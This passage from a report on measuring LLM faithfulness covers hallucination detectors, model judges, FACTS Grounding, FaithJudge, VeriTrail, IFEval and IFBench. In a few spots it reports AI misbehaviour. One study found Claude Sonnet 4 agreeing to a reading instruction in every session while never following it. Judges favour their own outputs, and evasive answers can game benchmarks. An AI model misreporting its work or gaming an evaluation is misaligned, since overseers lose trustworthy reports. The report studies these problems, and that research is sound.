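| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o with the best prompt on average | 77.4% | 62.5% |

FaithBench is an unfair test of HHEM because its creators selected articles on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed. HHEM-2.1-Open also has only 110 million parameters, and the commercial version may be better. Still, an average of 65.8 percent is weak support for ranking models whose rates differ by a point or two. Tamber and colleagues later proposed FaithJudge, a general model that judges new summaries with the help of human labels.

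### Evidence in distant passages

Many detectors can process only a few hundred words at once, so they split a long source into passages, score the claim against each one and keep the highest score. This works only if a single passage contains all the evidence. In the library notice, the closing date and the expected reopening are in different sentences, so a detector that compared "The closure is expected to last about a month" with one sentence at a time would find no support for it.

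Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, isolated this effect by running MiniCheck-7B on long documents both whole and split into passages of about 500 tokens. With the split documents, it accepted claims about 6 percent less often on average, and the change was concentrated in claims whose wording came from more than one passage. In 8 of 11 datasets, more than 10 percent of verdicts on these claims switched from supported to unsupported. Fewer than 5 percent switched the other way.

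This penalises models for drawing together facts from different pages, which readers want in a summary of a long report. Scores on LLM-AggreFact barely reflect the problem because, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, none of the datasets they collected requires evidence from widely separated places.

Reading the whole text at once avoids splitting it, but long texts are still harder to judge. In Honovich and colleagues' comparison, all three leading methods performed worse once the source text exceeded 200 tokens. Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2 percent for sources under 200 words and 74.7 percent for those of 800 words or more.

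Long responses are also hard to check. In one part of LLM-AggreFact, each claim is a news summary of about three sentences. Reader A caught only 21 of the 57 unfaithful summaries there, while GauntletScore caught 33, largely because it checked one sentence at a time and could isolate a single wrong detail. Splitting a response into sentences therefore helps, even though splitting single sentences into smaller claims did not improve MiniCheck.

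### Copied wording and paraphrase

Detectors rely heavily on how much wording a claim shares with its source. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appeared in the source text, then compared the verdicts of five detectors with human labels. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with the source. They also rejected many supported claims with the least overlap.

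A detector may therefore be as likely as a tired labeller to miss an error such as "reopens in early April", which drops the notice's "is expected to". A model that copies sentences from the source and changes one figure can look more faithful than one that explains the text accurately in its own words.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

The same detector score can mean different things on different kinds of text. Among summaries that score 0.6, nine in ten might be faithful for news articles but only six in ten for medical notes. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. Tang and colleagues used 0.5 for every dataset, because someone using the detector on a new kind of text would have no labels for choosing a threshold. Tuning the threshold made little difference to MiniCheck's accuracy, since most of its scores were near 0 or 1.

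The choice of detector makes more difference to the estimated fabrication rate. On summaries of broadcast interviews, five systems with balanced accuracies between 68 and 72 percent disagreed about how much fabrication there was. Godbole and Jia looked at the claim-level rate for the best summarising model, which shows how much room for improvement is left. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated this rate by 12.3 percentage points, and a small version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2. For whole summaries, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points respectively. On the RAGTruth data, all five systems overestimated the rate. The direction of the error was not predictable from the accuracy scores.

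The remedy is to have people label a sample of the texts that the detector will check, then choose the threshold at which the detector's reported fabrication rate matches the rate found by human labelers. Godbole and Jia found that this consistently reduced the error. It has to be repeated for each new kind of text, so the detector saves less human labeling work.

### Disagreement between detectors

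Two detectors that are both 77 percent accurate often flag substantially different sets of claims. Godbole and Jia compared the claims flagged by MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo. In 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either detector were flagged by both. A developer who studied the flagged responses to find out what was going wrong could reach different conclusions depending on the detector.

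*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of this problem. It compares six types of measure, from simple word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge, on four datasets of dialogue and question answering. The responses generated for the study came from 37 models in five families, using five methods of choosing each next word.

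Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, had labelled responses to compare with the measures. One measure, Critic, is an entailment-based classifier trained on dialogue. The table gives a score that combines precision and recall for both labels. Random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56.

| Dataset | Critic | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin, conversations from CMU | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Begin, Topical-Chat | 0.74 | 0.71 |
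| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Critic beat GPT-4 on two of the three Begin sets, which resemble Critic's training data, but did no better than guessing on HaluEval. The HaluEval dialogue result is more worrying because Critic was trained for that task and still failed when the examples came from a different source.

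The "mirage" arises when most responses in a dataset have the same label. On two of the Begin sets, two of the measures appeared to agree on more than 80 percent of responses. Kulkarni and colleagues found that both were labelling every response a hallucination. Because most of the responses were hallucinations, both were usually right, and their correct labels also overlapped with those of Critic and GPT-4. The measures' rankings of responses were otherwise only weakly correlated.

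The choice of measure also affected conclusions about the models. GPT-4 consistently judged larger models to be better, but their scores for similarity to the source text were sometimes worse. This conflict came partly from Google's Gemma models, which often declined to answer, lowering their similarity scores but raising their scores from Critic and GPT-4.

The study is limited evidence about current detectors because it didn't cover summarisation or test MiniCheck or HHEM, and several of its measures were already old. But Godbole and Jia's overlap figures show that the newer detectors have a milder form of the same weakness.

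### When a detector is the right choice

Some jobs need so many judgements that only trained detectors are practical, such as choosing the best-supported of twenty candidate responses to each request or filtering a million training examples. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that its detector checks a 4,096-token text in 0.6 seconds on a consumer graphics card, while a method that calls GPT-4 repeatedly takes up to 35 seconds. The detector's open version runs on an ordinary desktop processor, so developers can check confidential documents without sending them to an outside service.

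The other advantage is that a detector stored on the evaluator's own computer will give the same score next year, whereas a company can change its hosted model without notice. When Vectara reused a published prompt with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the precision and recall were nearly the reverse of the published values. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime.

This holds only if the evaluator keeps the same version of the detector. Vectara tested two versions of its detector, HHEM, on a summary that named the director and writers of the film *Boyhood*, although the source text named neither. The older version scored the summary 0.98 and the newer one 0.26. The upgrade was an improvement, but fabrication rates measured before and after it aren't comparable.

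A fixed detector is therefore well suited to testing successive versions of one product on the same source texts. Its false alarms will tend to affect each version similarly, as long as the style of the responses doesn't change much. Large differences are fairly safe to act on. Where human labels showed that one model was significantly more faithful than another, none of the five systems in Godbole and Jia's study significantly favoured the wrong one. The systems erred by missing real differences or finding differences that weren't there.

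Detectors can also reduce the number of claims a slower judge has to check. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two fast decision models both classified the claim as supported, with high confidence, in 20 percent of cases, and they were correct in 98.7 percent of those. The other 80 percent went to a more expensive general model.

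## Detecting fabrication with model judges

A model judge is a general language model that an evaluator prompts to grade another model's response. It usually costs far more per claim than a trained detector, but the evaluator can paste the labelling guide into the prompt, including any ruling on phrases like "reopens in early April", and revise the guide without training anything. The judge can also write out its reasons, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

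### Whole responses, sentences and claims

The simplest procedure is to give the judge the source text, the request and the response, and ask whether the whole response is faithful. Alternatively, the judge can label each sentence or span. In the most detailed procedure, it splits the response into claims and checks each one. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) uses a typical prompt for this, asking the judge to list the main factual claims, then mark each one "Yes", with the source sentence that supports it, or "No". The score is the share of claims marked "Yes".

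Here is how a judge that made no mistakes would grade response A, the summary of the library notice with the invented storm and the over-precise reopening date:

| Procedure | Verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | Not faithful | Fail |
| Each sentence | First sentence unsupported, second supported | 1 of 2 supported |
| Each claim | Storm and 1 April unsupported, other three claims supported | 3 of 5 supported |

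Only the last row shows what is wrong, because the first sentence of response A contains four of the five claims. To check the claim "The library reopens on 1 April", the judge looks for a supporting sentence in the notice. It finds only that the library "is expected to reopen in early April", so it should mark the claim "No". Requiring the judge to quote the notice also helps because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear there.

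The share of supported claims depends on how finely the judge splits the response. If it separates the closure from its date, and the loan extension from the new due date, response A has seven claims and scores 5 out of 7, or 71 percent instead of 60, even though the fabrications are the same. These scores are therefore comparable only if the same model splits every response with the same prompt.

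A careless split can also change what the response means:

| Text in response A | Faulty claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Loans due during the closure are extended to 15 April" | All loans are extended to 15 April | Creates an error, because the notice extends only some loans |
| "reopens on 1 April" | The library reopens in April | Hides the invented day |
| "for roof repairs after last winter's storm" | The closure is for roof repairs | Hides the storm |

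Splitting a claim can also lose the connections between facts. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, give the example of a company that bought two startups in 2020 "as part of its expansion into healthcare". A crude split might produce one claim about the purchases and another about the expansion. Both could be true even if the startups made video games and had nothing to do with the expansion. Their method also splits such claims, but only to help the judge find evidence. The judge then gives a verdict on the whole claim.

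Splitting a summary into claims may not be worth the effort. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 77.4 percent on whole summaries and 73.0 percent on lists of claims. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 58.6 percent on whole summaries and 67.8 percent on claims. The prompts also differed in other ways that could have affected the results, but splitting seems to help a weak judge more than a strong one.

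Judges also make mistakes on individual sentences. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a person who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29 percent. False alarms add up over a long response, just as fabrications do. If a judge had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm on each sentence, a faithful response of ten sentences would pass only 35 percent of the time.

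### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark relies entirely on model judges. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version. Human writers produced 1,719 requests, of which Google published 860 and kept 859 private. Each request comes with a document from the web and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. About half cover medicine or law, and the rest cover technology, finance and retail.

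In most requests, users ask the model to find facts or to find and summarise them. For example, one user asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for current window washers. Google excluded requests that needed creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so that a failure would be more likely to reflect fabrication than a lack of skill.

Models may have seen the documents during training. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters less than usual because the requests are new and every leading model has trained on much of the web. Their argument is fair for ranking models, but it offers less assurance about how a model will treat a confidential report it has never seen.

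Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge every response. A response counts as accurate only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of that model's responses the judge marks accurate. The final score is the average of the three percentages, with no vote on individual responses.

#### The check for evasive answers

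A model could do very well on this test by writing almost nothing. If asked what a research report gives as the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, it could answer that wind energy is renewable and clean "but it has some challenges too". This answer might be entirely faithful to the report, but it would tell the reader very little.

FACTS Grounding therefore has a separate eligibility check. The judges assess whether a response meets the user's request before they assess whether it is faithful (Google DeepMind, 2024). Each judge lists the instructions in the request, compares the response with a baseline response, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. If all three judges report major issues, the response counts as inaccurate even if it contains no fabrication.

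This lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 percent. It also moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The check is weak. Google tested it on 450 responses that people had labelled, and the published error rates suggest that Claude caught 37 percent of the ineligible responses, Gemini 26 percent and GPT-4o 19 percent. All three must agree that a response is ineligible, so together they can catch no more than GPT-4o does alone, or about one in five. Jacovi and colleagues chose the unanimity rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on faithfulness, so a moderately evasive model still has an advantage.

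### How much the judge's prompt matters

Google tried seven prompts with each judge on 402 responses that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It chose the prompt with the highest macro-F1, a measure that combines two kinds of mistake for each label. The published rates for GPT-4o with its best prompt fit the following counts, although it is unclear why they add up to 406 instead of 402.

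| | Judge: unfaithful | Judge: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| People: unfaithful | 42 | 20 |
| People: faithful | 59 | 285 |

For the label "unfaithful", precision is the share of the judge's flags that were right, 42 / 101 = 41.6 percent. Recall is the share of unfaithful responses that it flagged, 42 / 62 = 67.7 percent. F1 combines them in a way that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 51.5 percent.

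The same calculation for the label "faithful" gives 87.8 percent. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 69.7 percent.

On these counts, a judge that labeled every response "faithful" would have higher ordinary accuracy than GPT-4o, at 84.7 percent compared with 80.5 percent. Its macro-F1 would be only about 46 percent, because its F1 for the label "unfaithful" would be zero.

These are the macro-F1 scores for all seven prompts:

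| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 61.9 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
| Template from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers | 55.4 | 51.5 | 47.0 |
| Label every sentence, then give a final verdict | 70.2 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| Separate question about each span | 68.9 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Label every sentence and quote evidence | 55.4 | 66.0 | 66.8 |
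| The same, with stricter rules | 56.0 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Strict version plus a second check | 49.5 | 64.9 | 57.6 |

The prompt strongly affected how many unfaithful responses the judges caught. GPT-4o caught 6 percent when it gave one verdict on the whole response, and 68 percent when it had to label each sentence strictly and quote evidence. The same change raised Gemini's catch rate from 5 to 44 percent. An evaluator who had tried only the obvious whole-response prompt might have concluded that these models couldn't judge faithfulness.

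No single prompt was best for every judge. Under the strict prompt, the judge must treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable, and must not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". This corrected Gemini's and GPT-4o's leniency, but Claude was already stricter and rejected 35 percent of the faithful responses. The second check made all three judges worse. In that check, the judge gets only one sentence and the excerpt quoted for it, so it probably fails many sentences whose meaning depends on context.

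The winning scores are somewhat inflated because Google picked the best of seven prompts using the same responses it used to report their quality. Only 62 of those responses were unfaithful, so the 95 percent margin of error on GPT-4o's catch rate is about 12 percentage points.

The best prompt also depended on the measure. With balanced accuracy, the usual measure for trained detectors, Claude's best prompt would have been the one that asks about each span separately, which scored 78.3 percent compared with 71.7 percent for the prompt that Google chose. The span-by-span prompt catches more unfaithful responses but raises more false alarms, which macro-F1 penalises heavily when most responses are faithful.

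### Judges that favour their own responses

Google used judges from three companies because models tend to prefer their own writing. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own responses 3.23 percent higher on average than those of other models. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces this effect to roughly a third for any one model, but it doesn't help a model from a company with no judge on the panel.

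Comparing raw scores is a bad way to look for this bias, because judges also differ in strictness. On the public requests, GPT-4o judged 72 percent of its own responses accurate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 87 percent of them accurate, because GPT-4o graded every model's responses more strictly.

Differences in strictness between judges can be much larger than self-preference. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's answers to the same 511 requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged fabrication in 31 of its own responses and 29 of o3-mini's, so it didn't rank itself first. But o3-mini flagged 64 of its own responses, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 of o3-mini's. The three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, even though their counts differed by a factor of three. A panel of judges is therefore more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often each one fabricates.

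### Version 2 and the change of judges

In December 2025, Google replaced the judges but kept the same requests. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes this version 2, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with a slightly revised prompt. On 320 newly labelled responses, their macro-F1 scores were 65.3 and 65.2 percent, barely ahead of the 64.9 percent that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored with the old prompt.

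Those figures are lower than the scores of about 70 in version 1, but the new responses were evidently harder to judge. When Google tested the old judges on them, GPT-4o scored 59.7, Gemini 1.5 Pro 56.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53.2.

The scores for some of the models in version 2 were:

| Model | Responses judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
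| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Most of these scores have a 95 percent margin of error of about 2 points, so the models in second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, scored below its predecessor on this benchmark, although it had the best average across the four FACTS benchmarks. The other three cover images, memory and web search.

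The ranking differs sharply from Vectara's in places. GPT-4.1 fabricated less often than GPT-5 in Vectara's summaries, but here GPT-5 is 24 points ahead. GPT-5 is also one of the two judges, though favoring its own responses by a few points couldn't explain such a large gap. The tests use different requests, length limits and judges, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so it would be unwise to call either model more faithful in general.

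#### Why the old and new scores are not comparable

LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published results, lists 87.8 percent for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The FACTS Grounding results in Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), came from Kaggle, the data science site that hosts the leaderboard, when the old judges were still in use. Under the new judges, the Pro preview scored 74.2 percent and Flash scored 69.9 percent.

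The judges can account for a drop of this size. Cheng and colleagues published each judge's precision and recall on the 320 responses, 68 of which people had labelled as unfaithful. These figures are enough to calculate how many responses each judge passed.

| Judge | Version | Unfaithful responses caught | All responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 10 of 68 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 20 of 68 | 85% |
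| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 19 of 68 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 33 of 68 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 46 of 68 | 64% |

On average, the old judges would have passed 86 percent of these responses and the new judges 70 percent, a drop of 16 points on the same responses. Anyone who plotted FACTS Grounding scores through 2025 without noticing the change of judges would think that models had suddenly become less faithful.

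The new judges catch far more fabrication, but their absolute scores aren't clearly more accurate. People passed 79 percent of the same responses, about halfway between the two panels' pass rates. GPT-5 rejected 27 percent of the faithful responses. Evaluators can correct scores for known errors like these, but the published scores are uncorrected.

Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle in charge of keeping the private requests and testing the models. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 was in first place with 76.2 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score was about as large as the margin of error. GPT-5 had scored 69.6 percent and GPT-5.1 had scored 50.0 percent, so faithfulness to a document evidently doesn't improve steadily from one release to the next.

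### Showing the judge labelled errors

Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge has a judge model grade a new summary of an article, using other models' summaries of the same article as examples. The prompt includes the fabrications that people marked in those summaries, along with the relevant source passages and severity labels. If several of the summaries confuse two people in the article, the prompt contains marked examples of that mistake.

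FaithBench suited this test because it has ten labelled summaries of each article. The judge saw nine of them with their labels and graded the tenth.

| System | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summaries | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, best result without examples | 65.9% |
| o3-mini, best result without examples | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o with FaithJudge | 79.5% |
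| o3-mini with FaithJudge | 84.0% |

A gain of 15 points for o3-mini is large for a change that involves no training. The change also produced a better ranking of FaithBench's ten models. Of the 45 possible pairs, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human labels, while Vectara's HHEM ranking reversed 16.

The table leaves out summaries that people found questionable or harmlessly inaccurate. When Tamber and colleagues included them as unfaithful, o3-mini's accuracy with FaithJudge fell to 77.6 percent. Without examples, its accuracy was 65.2 percent. On RAGTruth, the examples raised its accuracy from 80.3 to 84.9 percent for news summaries, from 81.6 to 85.4 for question answering, and from 75.1 to 85.1 for descriptions of businesses.

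Even with examples, the judge was lenient. It passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted fabrications and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones. With more examples, it caught more fabrications but raised slightly more false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B, a weak judge, stayed at about 61 percent with or without examples.

The main drawback is that people have to label several summaries of every article before the method works. This ties an evaluator to a fixed set of articles, which could end up in training data. The examples may also become less useful as models improve, since examples of 2024 models' mistakes may not cover the mistakes newer models make. Still, labelling a few responses to each document is probably worth the money for a team that tests every release on the same hundred documents.

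### Responses produced in several steps

Many products write a response in several steps. To summarise a book, a model may first summarise each chapter, then summarise those summaries. A fabrication can enter at any step, and comparing the final summary with the book doesn't reveal which step introduced it.

VeriTrail, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, works backwards from the final text:

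1. A model splits the final text into claims.
2. For each claim, the judge looks at the texts that fed directly into the final step and selects the sentences that bear on the claim. It gives their ID numbers, and a program discards any number that doesn't exist, so the judge can't invent evidence.
3. The judge decides whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
4. The method moves back to the texts behind those texts and repeats the process. It stops when it reaches the source or after a set number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts.

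If a chapter summary supports a claim but the chapter itself doesn't, the model probably introduced the fabrication when it summarised that chapter. When a claim is supported, a person can trace it back to the source through the selected sentences.

The judge considers all the selected sentences together, so it avoids the trouble that many detectors have with evidence spread over several passages.

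Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, averaging 118,000 tokens each, and on 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one negative verdict | 84.6% | 83.0% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Judge given the 15 most relevant passages | 76.5% | 74.0% |
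| MiniCheck-7B | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro given the entire source | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini given as much of the source as fits | 58.2% | 61.5% |

When given an entire book, GPT-4.1 Mini caught only 18 percent of the unsupported claims in the book summaries. The fairest comparison for VeriTrail is with the judge that received the 15 most relevant passages, because both used GPT-4o and the same verdict prompt. When VeriTrail stopped after one negative verdict, it scored about 8 points higher than that judge on books and 9 points higher on news.

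The stopping rule controls how strict the method is. On books, stopping after one negative verdict caught 87 percent of unsupported claims but rejected 17 percent of supported ones. Requiring three in a row caught 71 percent and rejected only 4 percent. Someone checking medical summaries might prefer the first setting, while a developer looking for the step that causes most errors might prefer the second, to avoid investigating false alarms.

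### The mistakes that judges still make

A judge can give the right verdict or score for the wrong reason, so asking it to say exactly what is wrong is a harder test. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, tested models this way on about 1,400 short news summaries. The models had to describe each fabrication in a sentence, such as "the summary says both astronauts were 39, but the text says Armstrong was 38". GPT-4o then matched these descriptions with a list written by people, and its matching had 95 percent precision and 92 percent recall.

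Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, had an F1 score of 0.67. It found about two-thirds of the known fabrications, and about two-thirds of the faults it reported were real. All four models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better, but the kinds of mistakes they made are still informative.

Free reasoning about the whole summary scored an average of 0.60 across the four models, while a pipeline that split the summary into claims scored 0.55. Splitting also produced duplicate errors, which the models had to merge afterwards. For example, if a summary names the wrong company, every claim about that company contains the same mistake.

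#### Leniency

When Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked models only whether a summary contained an error, the models missed more faulty summaries than when they had to list the errors. They also raised fewer false alarms, but their overall F1 was lower. Perhaps having to list errors makes a model check the summary more thoroughly. This result and Google's comparison of prompts both support asking the model for individual errors and using a program to turn them into a verdict.

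Reviews of RAGTruth showed that human labellers miss errors too. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a model suggest further errors for people to review, the number of known fabrications rose by 31 percent. Of 500 summaries that earlier labellers had passed, 128 contained at least one fabrication.

#### Reliance on the judge's own knowledge

The fabrications that all four models missed most often were true statements that weren't in the source. One article reported that a Japanese spacecraft had landed on an asteroid, without naming the asteroid. The summary correctly called it Ryugu, which a judge can easily accept if it learned the name in training.

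Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing true additions that had gone undetected with similar but false ones, such as the wrong British city for a protest. The source supported neither version, so a judge using only the source should have treated them alike, but the judge caught 88.1 percent of the false ones.

This bias makes a knowledgeable model look more faithful to the source than it is, which is a serious problem for closed-domain evaluation. A judge and a model that learned from similar web pages tend to share background facts, so the judge is most likely to miss the additions the model is most likely to make. Private or invented source texts reduce the risk because the judge has no outside knowledge of them.

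Some evaluators write prompts that let the judge use outside knowledge. *HalluScan* (2026) has its judge check claims against the supplied context "and general knowledge", then calls the result a faithfulness score. With that prompt, a judge with information about last winter's storm could reasonably pass the claim in response A.

#### Confusion about omissions

Judges also reported details missing from the summary as fabrications, even though the prompt limited the check to what the summary contained. This was one of the two most common kinds of false alarm. The other was rejecting claims that followed from the text by simple deduction.

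A summary of the library notice that left out the roof repairs would be less complete, but it wouldn't contain anything false. An evaluator who wants to penalise the omission should measure coverage separately, because a combined verdict makes a cautious summary that omits details look as bad as one that invents them. A simple safeguard is to make the judge quote the words it objects to in the response, since an omission leaves it with nothing to quote.

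## Checking explicit constraints

A response can contain no fabrication and still break explicit constraints. A summary of the library notice might run to four sentences when the limit was two, or leave out the new due date. OpenAI's 2022 labelling form had a single yes-or-no label for all such constraints. Evaluators now usually check each constraint separately, by a method that suits it.

### Programs, judges and activity logs

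A short program can check a constraint on the form of a response, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a file format. The check takes very little compute and returns the same result every time. A person or a model has to judge a constraint on meaning, such as "use a friendly tone" or "explain why the library is closing", because good responses can use very different words. Other instructions are about how to do the work, such as "read every page before you answer", and a judge can't tell from the response alone whether the model followed them.

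Here is how some common closed-domain constraints fit this scheme:

| Constraint | Suitable check | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| At most two sentences | Program | Abbreviations also contain full stops |
| At most 20 percent of the source text's length | Program | Words, characters and tokens give different percentages |
| Quote the sentence that gives the due date | Program for the wording, judge for the choice of sentence | Line breaks and quotation marks may differ |
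| Return the dates in JSON, a standard data format | Program | Valid JSON can contain the wrong dates |
| State the new due date | Judge | Many wordings are correct |
| Write for eight-year-olds | Judge | People disagree about what is simple enough |
| Read every page first | Log of the model's actions | The response shows only the result |

To check a quotation, the program normalizes spacing and punctuation, then searches the source text for the quoted words. It will catch a changed digit that a tired reader might miss, but it can't check whether the model quoted the right sentence. For example, "It is expected to reopen in early April" would pass because it is an exact quotation from the notice, even though it doesn't help someone asking about loans.

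Length limits set as a percentage of the source text can be too strict when the source is short. Vectara's leaderboard allows summaries up to 20 percent of the passage's length. The library notice has 30 words, so the same limit would allow only six words, and Response A has 29.

To check whether a model followed an instruction about method, an evaluator needs a record of what the model did. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, told six models to open files one at a time with a reading tool, then checked the log of their tool calls. Under the default wording, none of the models complied in any of 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction in all ten of its sessions. Nine people who read only the models' written replies failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave better, but their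 written replies still wouldn't show whether they had complied. If a lawyer tells a model to read fifty contracts in full before listing their expiry dates, a correct list doesn't show that the model read them in full. An evaluator without a log should leave such instructions out of the test.

### IFEval and its two ways of scoring

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test that uses only program checks. It has 541 requests and 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas, a particular closing phrase, a certain number of bullet points or a response entirely in lowercase. One request is to say who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. Few real users would set that limit, but a program can check it without dispute.

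To build the test, Zhou and colleagues added one to three random constraints to each basic request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked and edited every request by hand.

The strict score checks each response exactly as the model wrote it, so a response can fail for a trivial reason. For example, if the request requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks break a simple text match.

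The loose score allows for this with three possible edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line and removing the last line. Each edit can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the response, including the original. The response passes if any version passes.

Suppose a model writes "Here is the summary." on its own line, then a correct two-sentence summary of the library notice. The response has three sentences, so it fails the strict check. It passes the loose check because removing the first line leaves two. But a three-sentence summary would also pass if its last sentence were on a separate line. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring misses some violations and treat it as a supplement to the strict score. If the library's software sends the model's text straight to members, the strict score is the relevant one.

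In 2023, GPT-4 met 83.57 percent of the constraints in IFEval under strict scoring and 85.37 percent under loose scoring. By June 2026, the top IFEval score on LLM Stats was 95.0 percent, for Qwen3.5-27B, a model small enough for many organisations to run themselves. IFEval therefore no longer distinguishes the leading models well.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

A model can do well on IFEval partly because its developer trained it on the same 25 types of constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested this with IFBench, which has 58 new types in seven groups. One constraint requires two statements for every question. One group involves copying parts of the input, which is similar to the quoting that closed-domain requests often require. They added one or two constraints to each of 300 requests from real chatbot users,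 and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request.

Leading models scored below 50 percent on IFBench when it was released. *STAIF* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 satisfied every constraint in 87.8 percent of IFEval's requests but only 38.7 percent of IFBench's, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.4 and 39.7 percent. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting. That is probably part of the explanation, but they also set out to write difficult constraints for IFBench, so some of the gap would exist even for a model that had seen neither test.

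Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 percent each. Scores differ surprisingly between developers. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, published scores of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9 percent for GPT-5.5. Three Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6 percent, including Claude Opus 4.7, which was near the top of Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. A team that needs summaries in a fixed format should therefore test models on that directly rather than rely on their general ranking.

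### Constraints met and requests fully met

When requests contain several constraints, evaluators can calculate two scores:

share of constraints met = constraints met / all constraints

share of requests fully met = requests with every constraint met / all requests.

The constraint-level score is the share of constraints met, and the prompt-level score is the share of requests in which every constraint is met. *STAIF*'s percentages above are prompt-level. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B met 647 of IFEval's 834 constraints (77.6 percent) but fully met only 380 of its 541 requests (70.2 percent).

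The gap grows as requests get longer. If a model meets each constraint 90 percent of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it meets all three constraints in a request is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 percent. With ten constraints it would be 35 percent. Failures needn't be independent, though. If the model always failed all three constraints together, 90 percent of requests would be fully correct. If it never failed more than one at a time, the figure would be 70 percent.

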